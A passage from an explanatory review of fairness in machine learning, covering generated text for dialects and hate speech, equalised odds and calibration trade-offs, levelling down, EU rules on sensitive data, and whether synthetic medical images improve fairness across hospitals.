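Language models write readable text, but not always in the language of the group it is meant to represent. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models and found that they favoured standard English continuations even after text in African American English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) concludes that being good at detecting the dialect's features doesn't make a model good at using them. For toxic comments, *ToxiGAN* (2026) suggests that safety training may keep language models from writing convincing examples. Generated text could fail to match its label, just as Stable Diffusion's waterbirds "on land" had water behind them.

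In *AIA²*, Rao, Han and Huang (2026) used a language model to improve a hate speech classifier. Their dataset, HateXplain, contains 14,995 posts from Twitter and Gab. Each post is labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal, with notes on which of eight communities it targets. The method doesn't use the community notes in training. It clusters posts by their content and the classifier's predictions, then looks for labels that are rarer in a cluster than in the whole dataset. The language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites the hardest posts with those labels, changing the sentence structure and replacing names, places and groups with others of the same kind.

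Rewriting the selected posts gave a worst-group accuracy of 57.7% on real posts, averaged over five runs. Group DRO reached 54.9%, and the best competing method, which uses subgroup labels, reached 56.7%. Paraphrasing random posts gave 53.7%. Copying the selected posts without rewriting them also gave 56.7%, so the generated text adds only about one point, and the choice of posts seems to matter more. The test set has 1,500 posts across eight communities. For a community with 200 posts, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way.

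Rewriting is risky because an insult aimed at one group may make no sense, or may not be hateful, when aimed at another. Rao and colleagues filter the rewrites partly by whether the classifier gives them the same prediction as the original post. This doesn't confirm that the label is correct, and because they start from the posts that are hardest for the classifier, it can favour rewrites that the classifier gets wrong in the same way.

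In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) compared generated and real text as training data for Korean dialects. The generated examples were sentences written by a language model, with rules used to replace standard Korean words and endings with regional ones. Han fine-tuned one model on 8,600 of these examples and another on 8,600 real ones, then tested both on 1,000 human sentences from five regions. The generated examples gave 71% of the real data's improvement in identifying the region, 64% in translating dialect into standard Korean, and 68% in writing dialect that resembled the human version. With about three times as many generated examples, the figure for identifying the region rose to 91%, but the other two hardly changed.

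On a score that counted regional words from a list, the larger generated set improved the model's match to the requested region 119% as much as the real data did. However, the rules could produce every item on that list. Han then withheld a fifth of the items from the rules and scored the model only on those. The gain in how dialectal the model's writing was dropped from 92% of the gain from real data to 8%. Scores that didn't depend on the list did not fall.

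*DialectLLM* (2026) reports that training on generated dialogues raised accuracy from 30% to about 90% on its own benchmark. This result calls for caution because a model could learn patterns from the generation process that real speakers don't use, even though the training and test sets share no seed words.

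## What equal accuracy within a class means for fairness

When the subgroups are groups of people, a classifier with no subgroup gap meets a fairness criterion that is older than model patching. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named it equalised odds. It requires that, among people with the same true label $Y$, the prediction $\hat Y$ does not depend on their group $A$. For a test that calls people ill (1) or healthy (0), and for two groups $a$ and $b$, this means

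$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=b)$$

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A=b)$$

The top line compares the true positive rates, which are the test's accuracies on ill people. The bottom line compares the false positive rates, which are one minus its accuracies on healthy people. So the test satisfies equalised odds exactly when the subgroup gap is zero in both classes. Equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues define it, requires a zero gap only in the class that brings an advantage, such as people who would repay a loan.

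Equal accuracy within each class guarantees equalised odds only when there are two classes and both contain the same groups. Suppose a classifier misdiagnoses 10% of melanomas in each of two groups, but calls the misdiagnosed ones harmless moles in one group and a different cancer in the other. The subgroup gap is zero, but equalised odds fails and the errors are far more dangerous for the first group.

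The invariance within coupled sets that Goel and colleagues aim for is stronger. Under their assumptions about coupled sets, it implies equalised odds.

### Equal overall accuracy and demographic parity

A test can have equal overall accuracy in two groups without having equal accuracy within each class. Suppose each group has 100 ill and 100 healthy people. In the first group, the test correctly identifies 95 of the ill and 75 of the healthy. In the second, it correctly identifies 75 of the ill and 95 of the healthy. It is right about 170 of 200 people in both groups, but it misses 25 ill people in the second group and only 5 in the first.

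Conversely, two groups can have equal accuracy within each class but different overall accuracy. If the test correctly identifies 95% of ill people and 75% of healthy people in both groups, its overall accuracy is 85% in a group where half the people are ill and 77% in a group where a tenth are.

Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions in every group, whatever the true labels. In CelebA, a much larger share of women than men are blond, so even a perfect hair-color classifier would violate it. Hardt and colleagues also object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the acceptance rates matched. They note that this can easily happen when there is little training data for the second group, which is also when people turn to model patching.

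### The conflict with equal predictive value

A doctor who sees a positive result wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill. This probability is the test's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), and it can differ between groups even when the error rates are the same. Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

| Out of 1,000 people | Group with 50% ill | Group with 10% ill |
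|---|---|---|
| Ill people with a positive result | 450 | 90 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 50 | 90 |
| Positive results that are right | 90% | 50% |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation between these quantities. If $p$ is the share of the group that is ill, and FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, then

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

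The test would need a false positive rate of 1.1% in the second group for 90% of positive results there to be correct while still finding 90% of the people who are ill. Healthy people in the first group would then be nine times as likely to get a false alarm as healthy people in the second.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both findings can be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The formula shows that at any cut-off with equal predictive value for both groups, the ratio of false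 to true positive rates must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without a cut-off. Suppose a score is calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% really are ill. The average score in a group then equals the share $\mu$ of its members who are ill. Let $x$ be the average score of healthy people and $y$ the average score of ill people, and require both to be the same in every group. Then

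$$(1-\mu)\,x+\mu\,y=\mu,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-\mu)\,x=\mu\,(1-y)$$

If $\mu$ differs between two groups, the same $x$ and $y$ can satisfy this in both only when $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues show that approximate versions of the conditions have the same problem. They don't recommend which condition to give up.

Generated images don't remove the conflict. If a hair-colour classifier were right on 90% of every subgroup in CelebA, about 74% of the women it called blond would be blond, but only 16% of the men. Balancing the training set makes blond hair equally common among men and women in that set, but not in the photographs the classifier is later used on. The probabilities of blond hair it gives for men may therefore be too high, and anyone who relies on them would have to recalibrate them on real data.

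### Levelling down

Some of the gap that CAMEL closes on Waterbirds closes because the classifier gets worse at the subgroups it used to handle best.

| Subgroup | Ordinary training | Group DRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.9% | 94.5% | 90.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 75.1% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 72.7% | 88.2% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 95.0% | 92.4% | 89.6% |

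On the balanced test set, CAMEL classifies more landbirds correctly overall than the ordinary classifier does, with 345 more correct on water and 182 fewer on land. But in the training set, 95% of the birds have their usual background. If the test images had the same mix, the ordinary classifier would misclassify about 3.2% of them and CAMEL about 9.5%.

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) reserves the term for losses that do nothing to help the worse-served group. By that definition, CAMEL's losses are probably not all levelling down. The ordinary classifier leans towards "landbird" whenever the background is land. Correcting this reduces errors on waterbirds on land, but inevitably causes some landbirds on land to be misclassified.

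The loss may still be larger than necessary. On the easier, cropped images that Sagawa and colleagues used, group DRO scored at least 91.4% on every subgroup, better than CAMEL on all four.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found clearer cases of unnecessary loss. They tested a range of fairness methods on CelebA, with men and women as the groups, and averaged the results over 13 attributes. Every existing method lowered accuracy for both the better-served and the worse-served group. One of these methods was their own version of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paired GAN faces, so adding generated data doesn't by itself prevent levelling down. The usual fairness measures didn't show this loss because they measure only the difference between groups.

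Zietlow and colleagues explain that large networks make almost no training errors, so there are almost none to equalise, which also applies to group DRO. The gap appears on new images, and the methods narrowed it by making the classifier worse in general, which harms the better-served group more.

The paper's own method, g-SMOTE, also generates faces. Like SMOTE, it blends similar examples with the same label, but instead of blending the photographs themselves, it blends the vectors from which a GAN would produce them. An adaptive version measures performance on held-out photographs during training and generates more faces for whichever group is doing worst.

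With 10,000 training images, adaptive g-SMOTE raised average accuracy over 32 attributes from 85.7% to 85.9% for the sex with lower accuracy, and from 89.4% to 89.6% overall. The difference in true positive rates between men and women grew from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at that difference would have rejected the method, even though it slightly improved accuracy for the worse-served group. However, g-SMOTE also lowered the true positive rate on the 13 attributes, which would be a serious drawback in a test for cancer.

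The trade-off between groups reappeared when Zietlow and colleagues divided people by both sex and true label, as model patching does. With 160,000 training images, adaptive g-SMOTE raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. Generating faces without favouring the worst group left that group's accuracy at 61.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from favouring it.

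### Whether such losses are acceptable

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue against levelling down with a hypothetical program that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients. Its developers could label more borderline Black patients "high risk", which would find more cancers but also cause more false alarms. If a gap remained, they could close it by missing more cancers in white patients. Nobody would benefit from this last step, because correctly diagnosing one patient takes nothing away from another.

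Mittelstadt and colleagues also think levelling down can express contempt for the group it is supposed to help. Jackson, Mississippi, responded to an order to desegregate its public swimming pools by closing them all. Black and white residents then had equal access, but the city had shown that it would rather have no pools than let them swim together.

Some philosophers hold that equality is good in itself, which would justify a loss even if nobody gained from it. Most egalitarians also care how well off people are, so the more persuasive defences rest on consequences. When a good is scarce, such as a university place, removing one group's unearned advantage gives others a better chance. A temporary loss can also put pressure on people in power. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state decided whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could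 similarly withhold an accurate classifier from the majority until it worked for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such reasons can be valid, but say developers of fair classifiers rarely give them.

A stronger defence of accuracy losses like CAMEL's is that part of the lost accuracy came from using the background to identify the bird. The ordinary classifier would lose that part anyway wherever birds and backgrounds go together less often. This is a good reason to accept the loss if the classifier will be used in many places, but a poor one if the mix of cases will stay the same.

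Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the demand for equality with a minimum that every group must reach. A group's performance may then fall only if that is necessary to improve another's. They tried this on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for fairness methods, and raised women's rate of positive decisions to the men's level without lowering the men's. This lowered overall accuracy more than the usual way of equalising the rates, and they report results only on the training data.

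Which methods pass depends heavily on the minimum accuracy chosen. In the Waterbirds table, group DRO would pass at a minimum of 83% while keeping 94.5% accuracy on landbirds on land. At 85% only CAMEL would pass, and at 90% none of the three methods would.

### When the attribute should affect the answer

The background of a photo doesn't change a bird's species, but a birdwatcher would reasonably treat it as a hint. A patient's age or sex can be much stronger evidence for a diagnosis. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray is ten times as common in people with a disease as in people without it, and the disease affects 1% of 30-year-olds and 20% of 70-year-olds. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a patient with the shadow has the disease is 9% at age 30 and 71% at age 70. A consistency loss across ages would push the classifier to give both patients the same answer, which would be wrong for at least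 one of them.

Equalised odds allows a classifier to use age. Hardt and colleagues' method for achieving it adjusts an existing classifier, using a separate cut-off for each group where necessary. But a classifier that uses age as in the X-ray example will usually detect a higher proportion of illness in older patients and raise more false alarms among healthy older patients. It will have a subgroup gap in both classes, even though it is using the evidence correctly. Someone has to decide whether equal error rates matter more than accurate probabilities.

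Statistics can't be used to determine which attributes are legitimate. Hardt and colleagues show that two situations can produce the same joint distribution of predictions, groups and outcomes, while the attribute affects the outcome in different ways. A fairness test based only on these three quantities gives the same result in both, even if most people would call one fair and the other unfair. Telling them apart requires knowing how the attribute, the other features and the outcome are related.

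The labels can also be unfair. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite evidence that doctors disproportionately misdiagnose heart disease in women. A classifier trained and tested on those diagnoses could have no accuracy gap between the sexes and still miss the women whom doctors missed. Mittelstadt and colleagues also describe triage systems that use the predicted cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient is. Less is spent on people with poor access to care, so such a system can predict costs equally well for every group and still underestimate how ill some of them are.

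Skin tone is a harder case for model patching. Goel and colleagues note that skin cancer datasets consist overwhelmingly of images of light skin, so a classifier may do worse on darker skin. Skin tone shouldn't determine whether a lesion is malignant, but the same cancer may look different on dark skin. If so, a translator that only recoloured the surrounding skin would produce a misleading counterpart, and a consistency loss would teach the classifier to expect lesions on dark skin to look like those on light skin.

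### Who defines the groups

All these measures depend on someone sorting people into groups. In CelebA, annotators labeled the gender of the person in each photograph as "male" or "not male", without that person's input. A classifier can have no accuracy gap between these two groups and still fail people who were put in the wrong group or who fit neither.

People also belong to several groups at once, and checking one attribute at a time can miss a large gap. This example uses made-up accuracies and equal numbers of people in each cell:

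| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Men | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Average | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Accuracy is the same for women and men, and for lighter and darker skin, but it is 20 points lower for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men than for lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men.

As attributes are added, the test data quickly becomes too sparse to check every combination. Five attributes with two values each divide a class into 32 subgroups. A test set with 500 people in each of two classes would have about 16 people per subgroup, and an accuracy near 84% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Text prompts make it easy to generate training images for all 32 subgroups, but those images don't add real people to the test set. Researchers have to choose which combinations to check, and people from the affected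 groups may know better than the developers which ones matter.

### Generated data in place of real people

A developer who can generate photographs of an underrepresented group may see no reason to recruit its members. Whitney and Norman (2024) call this "diversity-washing". The dataset looks diverse, but the people it is supposed to represent did not contribute to it and had no chance to refuse.

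Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) give a statistical reason for this concern in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*. A generator trained only on a biased dataset has no new information about the people missing from that dataset. Its output may make training more stable, but the studies they cite found modest gains at best over simple oversampling or SMOTE. They think Bing and colleagues probably overstate the benefits when they claim that such data make datasets more representative and classifiers fairer.

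The objection is weaker for a general-purpose generator, because it was trained on many pictures outside the dataset. Kulynych and colleagues accept that outside sources can help if they contain relevant information about the missing people. Collecting real data also has drawbacks. Few people have a given rare disease, and repeated requests for photographs would burden them most. But the pictures used to train the generator also show real people, many of whom probably never agreed to this use, so generating images doesn't solve the problem of consent.

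Testing still requires images of real people. Kulynych and colleagues point out that developers often lack data from the population they need to test on, in which case nobody can tell whether the generated data helped or did harm. But testing takes fewer examples than training, perhaps hundreds instead of thousands, so a developer could train partly on generated images and still test on real ones. Zietlow and colleagues, whose own method generates faces, still advise developers to gather more real data for the group on which the model performs worst.

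### The EU rule on sensitive data

The EU's AI Act requires developers to consider synthetic data as an alternative before they use sensitive data to correct bias. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), moved this rule from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. The Official Journal of the European Union published the amending law on 24 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

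The AI Act text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that detecting and correcting the bias "cannot be effectively fulfilled by processing other data, including synthetic or anonymised data".

The European Commission had proposed a broader rule that would open such processing to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to a Council of the EU document. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked for a strict necessity test and a clearly limited scope, the National Law Review reports. The final law keeps the necessity test, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the law as extending the legal basis for certain bias-detection work. The obligations for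 many high-risk systems will now start only in 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick.

For model patching, the condition probably affects training and testing differently. If generated images correct a bias against an ethnic group well enough, a developer will find it hard to justify training on real patients' ethnic data. But the developer needs real test images from patients whose ethnicity is recorded to check that the bias has been corrected. The condition doesn't specify how well synthetic data must work to count as effective, so regulators and courts may have to decide how large a remaining gap justifies using the real data.

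## Whether the gains hold on new hospitals and populations

A developer who closes a subgroup gap on one hospital's images will often want to use the classifier at other hospitals. Testing it on held-out images from the original hospital gives little evidence of whether it will work elsewhere. Rebalancing a test set, as in Waterbirds, changes the number of images in each subgroup but not their source. External data come from a hospital or population that supplied no labeled training data.

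Rebalancing is a milder test than it looks. The accuracy of a classifier $f$ on the part of class $y$ with attribute $a$ is

$$P\bigl(f(X)=y\mid Y=y,\,A=a\bigr)$$

Whether the gains hold at a new hospital depends on what the images in each subgroup look like, not on how many there are. Rebalancing the test set changes the average accuracy and gives a more precise estimate for rare subgroups, but each subgroup's expected accuracy stays the same, and so does the gap. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) shows that for an equalised-odds gap to carry over to a new site, $P(X\mid Y,A)$, the distribution of images given the label and subgroup, must be the same at both sites. A hospital that differs only in having more elderly patients can meet this condition, but one with different cameras or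 more advanced cases of the same disease does not.

Waterbirds and CelebA have no external test set. CAMEL's skin-lesion scores come from the same validation images that Goel and colleagues used to choose their settings, so they don't measure performance on fresh data. External tests can give much worse results than internal ones. A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025), found that specificity (accuracy on healthy people) fell by up to 24%, though sensitivity (accuracy on ill people) stayed above 85% in most external tests.

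### Slides, X-rays and skin photographs

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested whether adding generated images to the training data improves classifiers on external data in three medical tasks. They trained a diffusion model on images labelled with the diagnosis and, for two of the tasks, the hospital or a demographic attribute. For those two tasks, they generated images evenly across hospitals or groups while keeping the usual share of each diagnosis. They trained a classifier on real and generated images, choosing the ratio of the two on validation data. They tuned the other settings for a baseline classifier trained without generated images and reused them for the new classifier, which if anything favours the baseline.

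| | Lymph node slides | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect spread of breast cancer | Detect five conditions | Recognise 27 conditions, three of them high-risk cancers |
| Labeled training data | Three hospitals | CheXpert, from Stanford | Patients in Hawaii and California |
| External test data | 85,054 image patches from another hospital | 17,723 images from ChestX-ray14 | 6,639 images from Australia, 3,900 from Colombia |
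| Unlabeled images used to train the generator | 1.8 million from the training hospitals | None | Images from all three populations |
| Generated share of classifier's training data | 50% | 100% | 75% |

On the slides, the apparent benefit of generated images depends on the baseline. Training with both generated images and random colour changes raised accuracy at the external hospital by 48.5%, in relative terms, over training with neither. But this was only 3.2% better than using colour changes alone, which must therefore have given an improvement of about 44%. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and randomly changing the colours is an easy way to prepare a classifier for that.

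Generated images helped more at the training hospitals when labels were scarce. A classifier trained with generated images and only 1 to 10 labeled images from each of two hospitals matched one trained on 1,000 labeled images from each without generated images. The accuracy gap between the training hospitals also narrowed, by 20 points according to the paper's text and 30 according to a summary table. Ktena and colleagues had only one external test hospital, so they could not measure such a gap on external data.

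For the X-rays, neither the generator nor the classifier was trained on images from the external dataset. Average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) still rose there by a relative 5.2%, and the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%, or 0.031, which implies that it fell from about 0.070 to 0.039. AUC for an enlarged heart rose by 21.1%, while the external results for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, barely changed.

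ChestX-ray14 has no race labels, so nobody could check whether the race gap also narrowed there. On CheXpert, the gap between the best- and worst-performing racial groups fell by 31.7%, but some race labels covered only about 30 people, so sampling error could account for much of the change.

The skin experiment produced the largest gain. Ktena and colleagues removed training images until the underrepresented sex had at most 100. Generated images then raised sensitivity to the three high-risk cancers by a relative 27.3% on data from the original source and 63.5% on the Australian images. The gap between men and women in the Australian data shrank by a factor of 7.5. If the absolute reduction of 0.044 in the summary table refers to the same comparison, the gap fell from about 5 points to less than 1.

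Those figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers had created most of the shortage by removing images of one sex. That sex made up a larger share of the Australian test set than of the original data, so an improvement for it had an unusually large effect on the overall score. The generator had also trained on unlabeled images from Australia and Colombia. A developer could do the same only by collecting images from the new population in advance, though doctors would not need to label them.

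Neither external skin dataset has skin-tone labels, so the study doesn't show whether the method works equally well on light and dark skin in a new population. It also doesn't test group DRO or last-layer retraining. Ktena and colleagues tried oversampling on the skin images only, where it narrowed the gap slightly.

They suggest that generated images help because they show typical cases and because they make the classifier's features more similar across populations. The second explanation seems incomplete, since RandAugment, a set of standard image alterations, made the features even more similar but did not improve sensitivity to the high-risk cancers in Australia. On the first explanation, three dermatologists judged only half of the generated skin images good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis of those images was right 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% other dermatologists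 achieved on real images.

### RoentGen-v2

In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) tested generated chest X-rays on four external datasets. Their generator, RoentGen-v2, is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on about 68,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a Boston hospital. Each prompt gives an age, a race and a sex, followed by the findings from a real radiology report. The researchers reused every report for all eight combinations of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups.

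Other networks then checked whether each image appeared to match the requested age, sex and race. Prompts that kept failing were discarded, leaving 565,154 images. The resulting set was less balanced than intended because about 37% of the prompts for Asian patients failed, compared with well under 1% for each other group. Only 2,452 of the real training images showed Asian patients.

Moroianu and colleagues compared four ways of training a classifier. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the disease labels.

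| Training data | MIMIC-CXR, Boston (internal) | CheXpert, Stanford | NIH, Maryland | PadChest, Spain | VinDr, Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.772 | 0.700 | 0.661 | 0.721 | 0.641 |
| Generated only | 0.756 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.753 | 0.635 |
| Real and generated mixed | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.696 | 0.753 | 0.641 |
| Generated first, then real | 0.798 | 0.732 | 0.726 | 0.781 | 0.683 |

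Training on generated images and then on real ones gave the highest score at every site, although its lead over training on a mixture of the two was negligible at Stanford. Compared with training on real images alone, it raised the score by 0.026 in Boston and by 0.032 to 0.065 at the external sites. Mixing the images helped at three external sites but not in Boston or Vietnam.

A classifier trained first on generated images needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match one trained on all 66,000. A hospital with only 10,000 labeled X-rays might not get the same result, because the generator had learned from nearly all of the 66,000. The comparison also leaves out resampling and group DRO, so it doesn't show whether using generated images beats those methods on external data.

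To measure fairness, the researchers divided patients by sex and race, or by sex and age, and compared the best- and worst-performing groups. They also calculated the underdiagnosis gap, which is the difference between groups in how often the classifier reports "no finding" for patients who do have a finding. The table compares training on real images only with training on generated images first and then real ones.

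| Test data | Groups | AUROC gap | Underdiagnosis gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (internal) | Sex and race | 0.149 → 0.149 | 26.0 → 21.0 points |
| | Sex and age | 0.110 → 0.104 | 61.4 → 51.9 |
| Stanford | Sex and race | 0.051 → 0.038 | 12.3 → 9.9 |
| | Sex and age | 0.114 → 0.085 | 43.4 → 34.6 |
| Maryland | Sex and age | 0.210 → 0.168 | 34.9 → 26.9 |
| Spain | Sex and age | 0.295 → 0.315 | 60.3 → 49.0 |

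Moroianu and colleagues report that the AUROC gap fell by 16.0% on average at the external sites, though it rose by 6.8% in Spain. The before-and-after confidence intervals overlap in every comparison. The evidence for narrower AUROC gaps is therefore weaker than the evidence for better overall performance, although the overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement, since both classifiers were tested on the same patients.

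There is little sign that gaps narrowed because the better-performing groups got worse. All eight groups defined by sex and age improved on every dataset where the researchers tested them. In Spain, the gap grew only because groups that were already doing well gained more. In Boston, Asian women were the only group defined by sex and race that did not clearly improve, which may be related to the shortage of real and generated images of Asian patients.

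The underdiagnosis gap narrowed in every row, but this could be partly because the classifier reports "no finding" less often, which also causes more false alarms. The best training method depends on the measure. For groups defined by sex and age, training on generated images alone left the smallest underdiagnosis gaps, followed by the mixture. The gap in Spain was still 49 points after the improvement. The researchers could not calculate either gap for Vietnam because more than 83% of patients lacked a recorded age or sex.

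### Chest X-ray studies from 2026

*Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14. For both the classifiers trained only on real images and those trained on a mix of real and generated images, all three tests are internal, because the training data included 70% of each dataset. With one network, adding generated images raised AUC from 0.818 to 0.841 on CheXpert, from 0.813 to 0.821 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.792 to 0.858 on ChestX-ray14.

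Only the classifiers trained solely on generated images were tested on external data. The generator was trained on CheXpert, so MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14 were external for these classifiers. CheXNet, an older X-ray classifier, scored 0.796 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.787 on ChestX-ray14 after training on generated images, compared with 0.776 and 0.762 after training on real images from all three datasets.

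Surprisingly, 84,000 generated images were better training data than real X-rays from the test hospitals. In Moroianu and colleagues' experiment, generated images alone did worse than real ones at the home hospital. Rehman and colleagues also obtained high scores with CXR-CLIP, but its image encoder had already been trained on X-rays and reports, so it did not learn about X-rays from the generated images alone.

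In their fairness results, the AUC gap fell from 0.030 to 0.003 between the sexes, from 0.062 to 0.010 between races and from 0.058 to 0.008 between age groups as the share of generated images rose from 0% to 100%. The paper doesn't name the test set. It probably isn't one of the three in the main comparison, because the starting AUC of 0.911 is far above the real-only scores there. It is also unclear how much demographic balance contributed to the smaller gaps. The researchers had balanced their CheXpert images by disease and demographic group, but only about a tenth of the generated images had demographic labels.

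*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports fairness improvements of 95.9% for skin images, 80.0% for chest X-rays and 35.2% for brain scans. These figures come from the datasets that supplied the training images. The researchers then used three external collections and concluded that the gains extend beyond the original data.

Their generator is also designed to preserve how a disease looks in different groups. In blinded comparisons, experts chose the generated image over the original as the better match for the disease in 85% of skin pairs but only 25% of brain scan pairs. Images that experts prefer aren't necessarily good training data. If generated lesions look more typical than real ones, a classifier trained on them could do poorly on the ambiguous cases that occur in practice.

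A generator may also have to produce images of groups that are almost absent from its training data. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem. In its MIMIC-CXR training data, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race had 47 to 92 images, from as few as 26 patients. The researchers removed 16 combinations from the training data, eight at a time, and used the generator to produce images of them. CompDiff represents age, sex and race separately, so it can combine what it learned about elderly patients, Asian patients and women even if its training data included no elderly Asian women.

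For all 16 missing combinations, CompDiff's images were closer on average to the real ones than RoentGen-v2's were. Pretraining on CompDiff images also improved classification on MIMIC-CXR and on CheXpert, the only external dataset of the two. But the missing combinations came from the same hospital as the training data, so the experiment shows that a generator can fill an empty subgroup at a hospital it was trained on. That is easier than reproducing the patients and equipment of a hospital absent from its training data.

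### Whether fairness transfers between sites

A classifier that is fair where its developers trained it can be unfair elsewhere. Schrouff and colleagues trained one to recognise skin conditions from photographs taken at 17 sites in two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the classifier's top three suggestions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new patients from the same service, but 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

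The Colombian patients were older than the US patients, and the mix of conditions differed even among people of the same age and sex. The photographs differed too. Among older women with one common type of benign growth, the median number of images per case was three in the United States and five in Colombia. The condition on $P(X\mid Y,A)$ therefore failed, and correcting only the age distribution would not have been enough.

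Their other example shows that narrowing a gap where the model was trained can accompany a wider gap in another setting. They predicted which intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital would stay more than three days, training on the general units and testing on the cardiac units of the same hospital. Before any correction, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both. Adjusting the predictions to equalise error rates in the general units reduced the gap there to 0.8 points, but the gap in the cardiac units rose to 11.4 points.

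Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, using ordinary training, resampling, group DRO and other methods that don't generate images. They then tested them on five other datasets. Classifiers with a high AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a high AUROC on the other datasets.

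Fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the gap between age groups in Boston correlated strongly with the gap elsewhere (0.98). For a collapsed lung and groups defined by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so classifiers that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

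Moving a classifier to a new hospital can open a gap between groups by raising its error rate more for one group than another. One classifier trained at Stanford was about equally likely to miss illness in men and women there. In Boston, its rate of missed illness rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men. Methods that equalise errors in the training data don't directly address this uneven change.

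Yang and colleagues then compared eight rules for choosing a classifier using only data from the home hospital, across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Among classifiers with adequate overall performance, choosing the one whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics led to smaller external gaps than choosing the one with the smallest gap at home. The best training method was an adversarial one that removes demographic information from the features.

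The evidence for these rules is weaker than p-values as small as $10^{-94}$ suggest. A comparison of 42 settings can't produce p-values that small. They evidently come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the same settings, and more resamples would make them even smaller. The size and consistency of the difference across the 42 settings are more informative.

Still, the finding gives some reason to hope that the invariance CAMEL aims for would transfer. On handwritten digits, CAMEL left much less subgroup information in the features than ordinary training did. None of the studies above showed this for generated medical images. Plots in Rehman et al. and Li et al. show demographic groups overlapping more, but a two-dimensional plot can hide information that a classifier could still use.

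The skin study by Ktena and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether patching makes fairness transfer to new populations. Generated images maintained or improved fairness across sex and age on both the Australian and the Colombian data. However, the generator had trained on unlabeled images from both places, so the result is better evidence that patching helps adapt a classifier to places known in advance than that it helps in places the generator has not seen.

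### Checking a classifier at a new hospital

Without labeled test cases from a new hospital, a developer can't tell whether generated images reduced errors there. Kulynych and colleagues call this a circular problem, because a shortage of such data is often the reason for generating images. Cross-validation at the home hospital isn't enough, because it could show an improvement that disappears or reverses with different patients.

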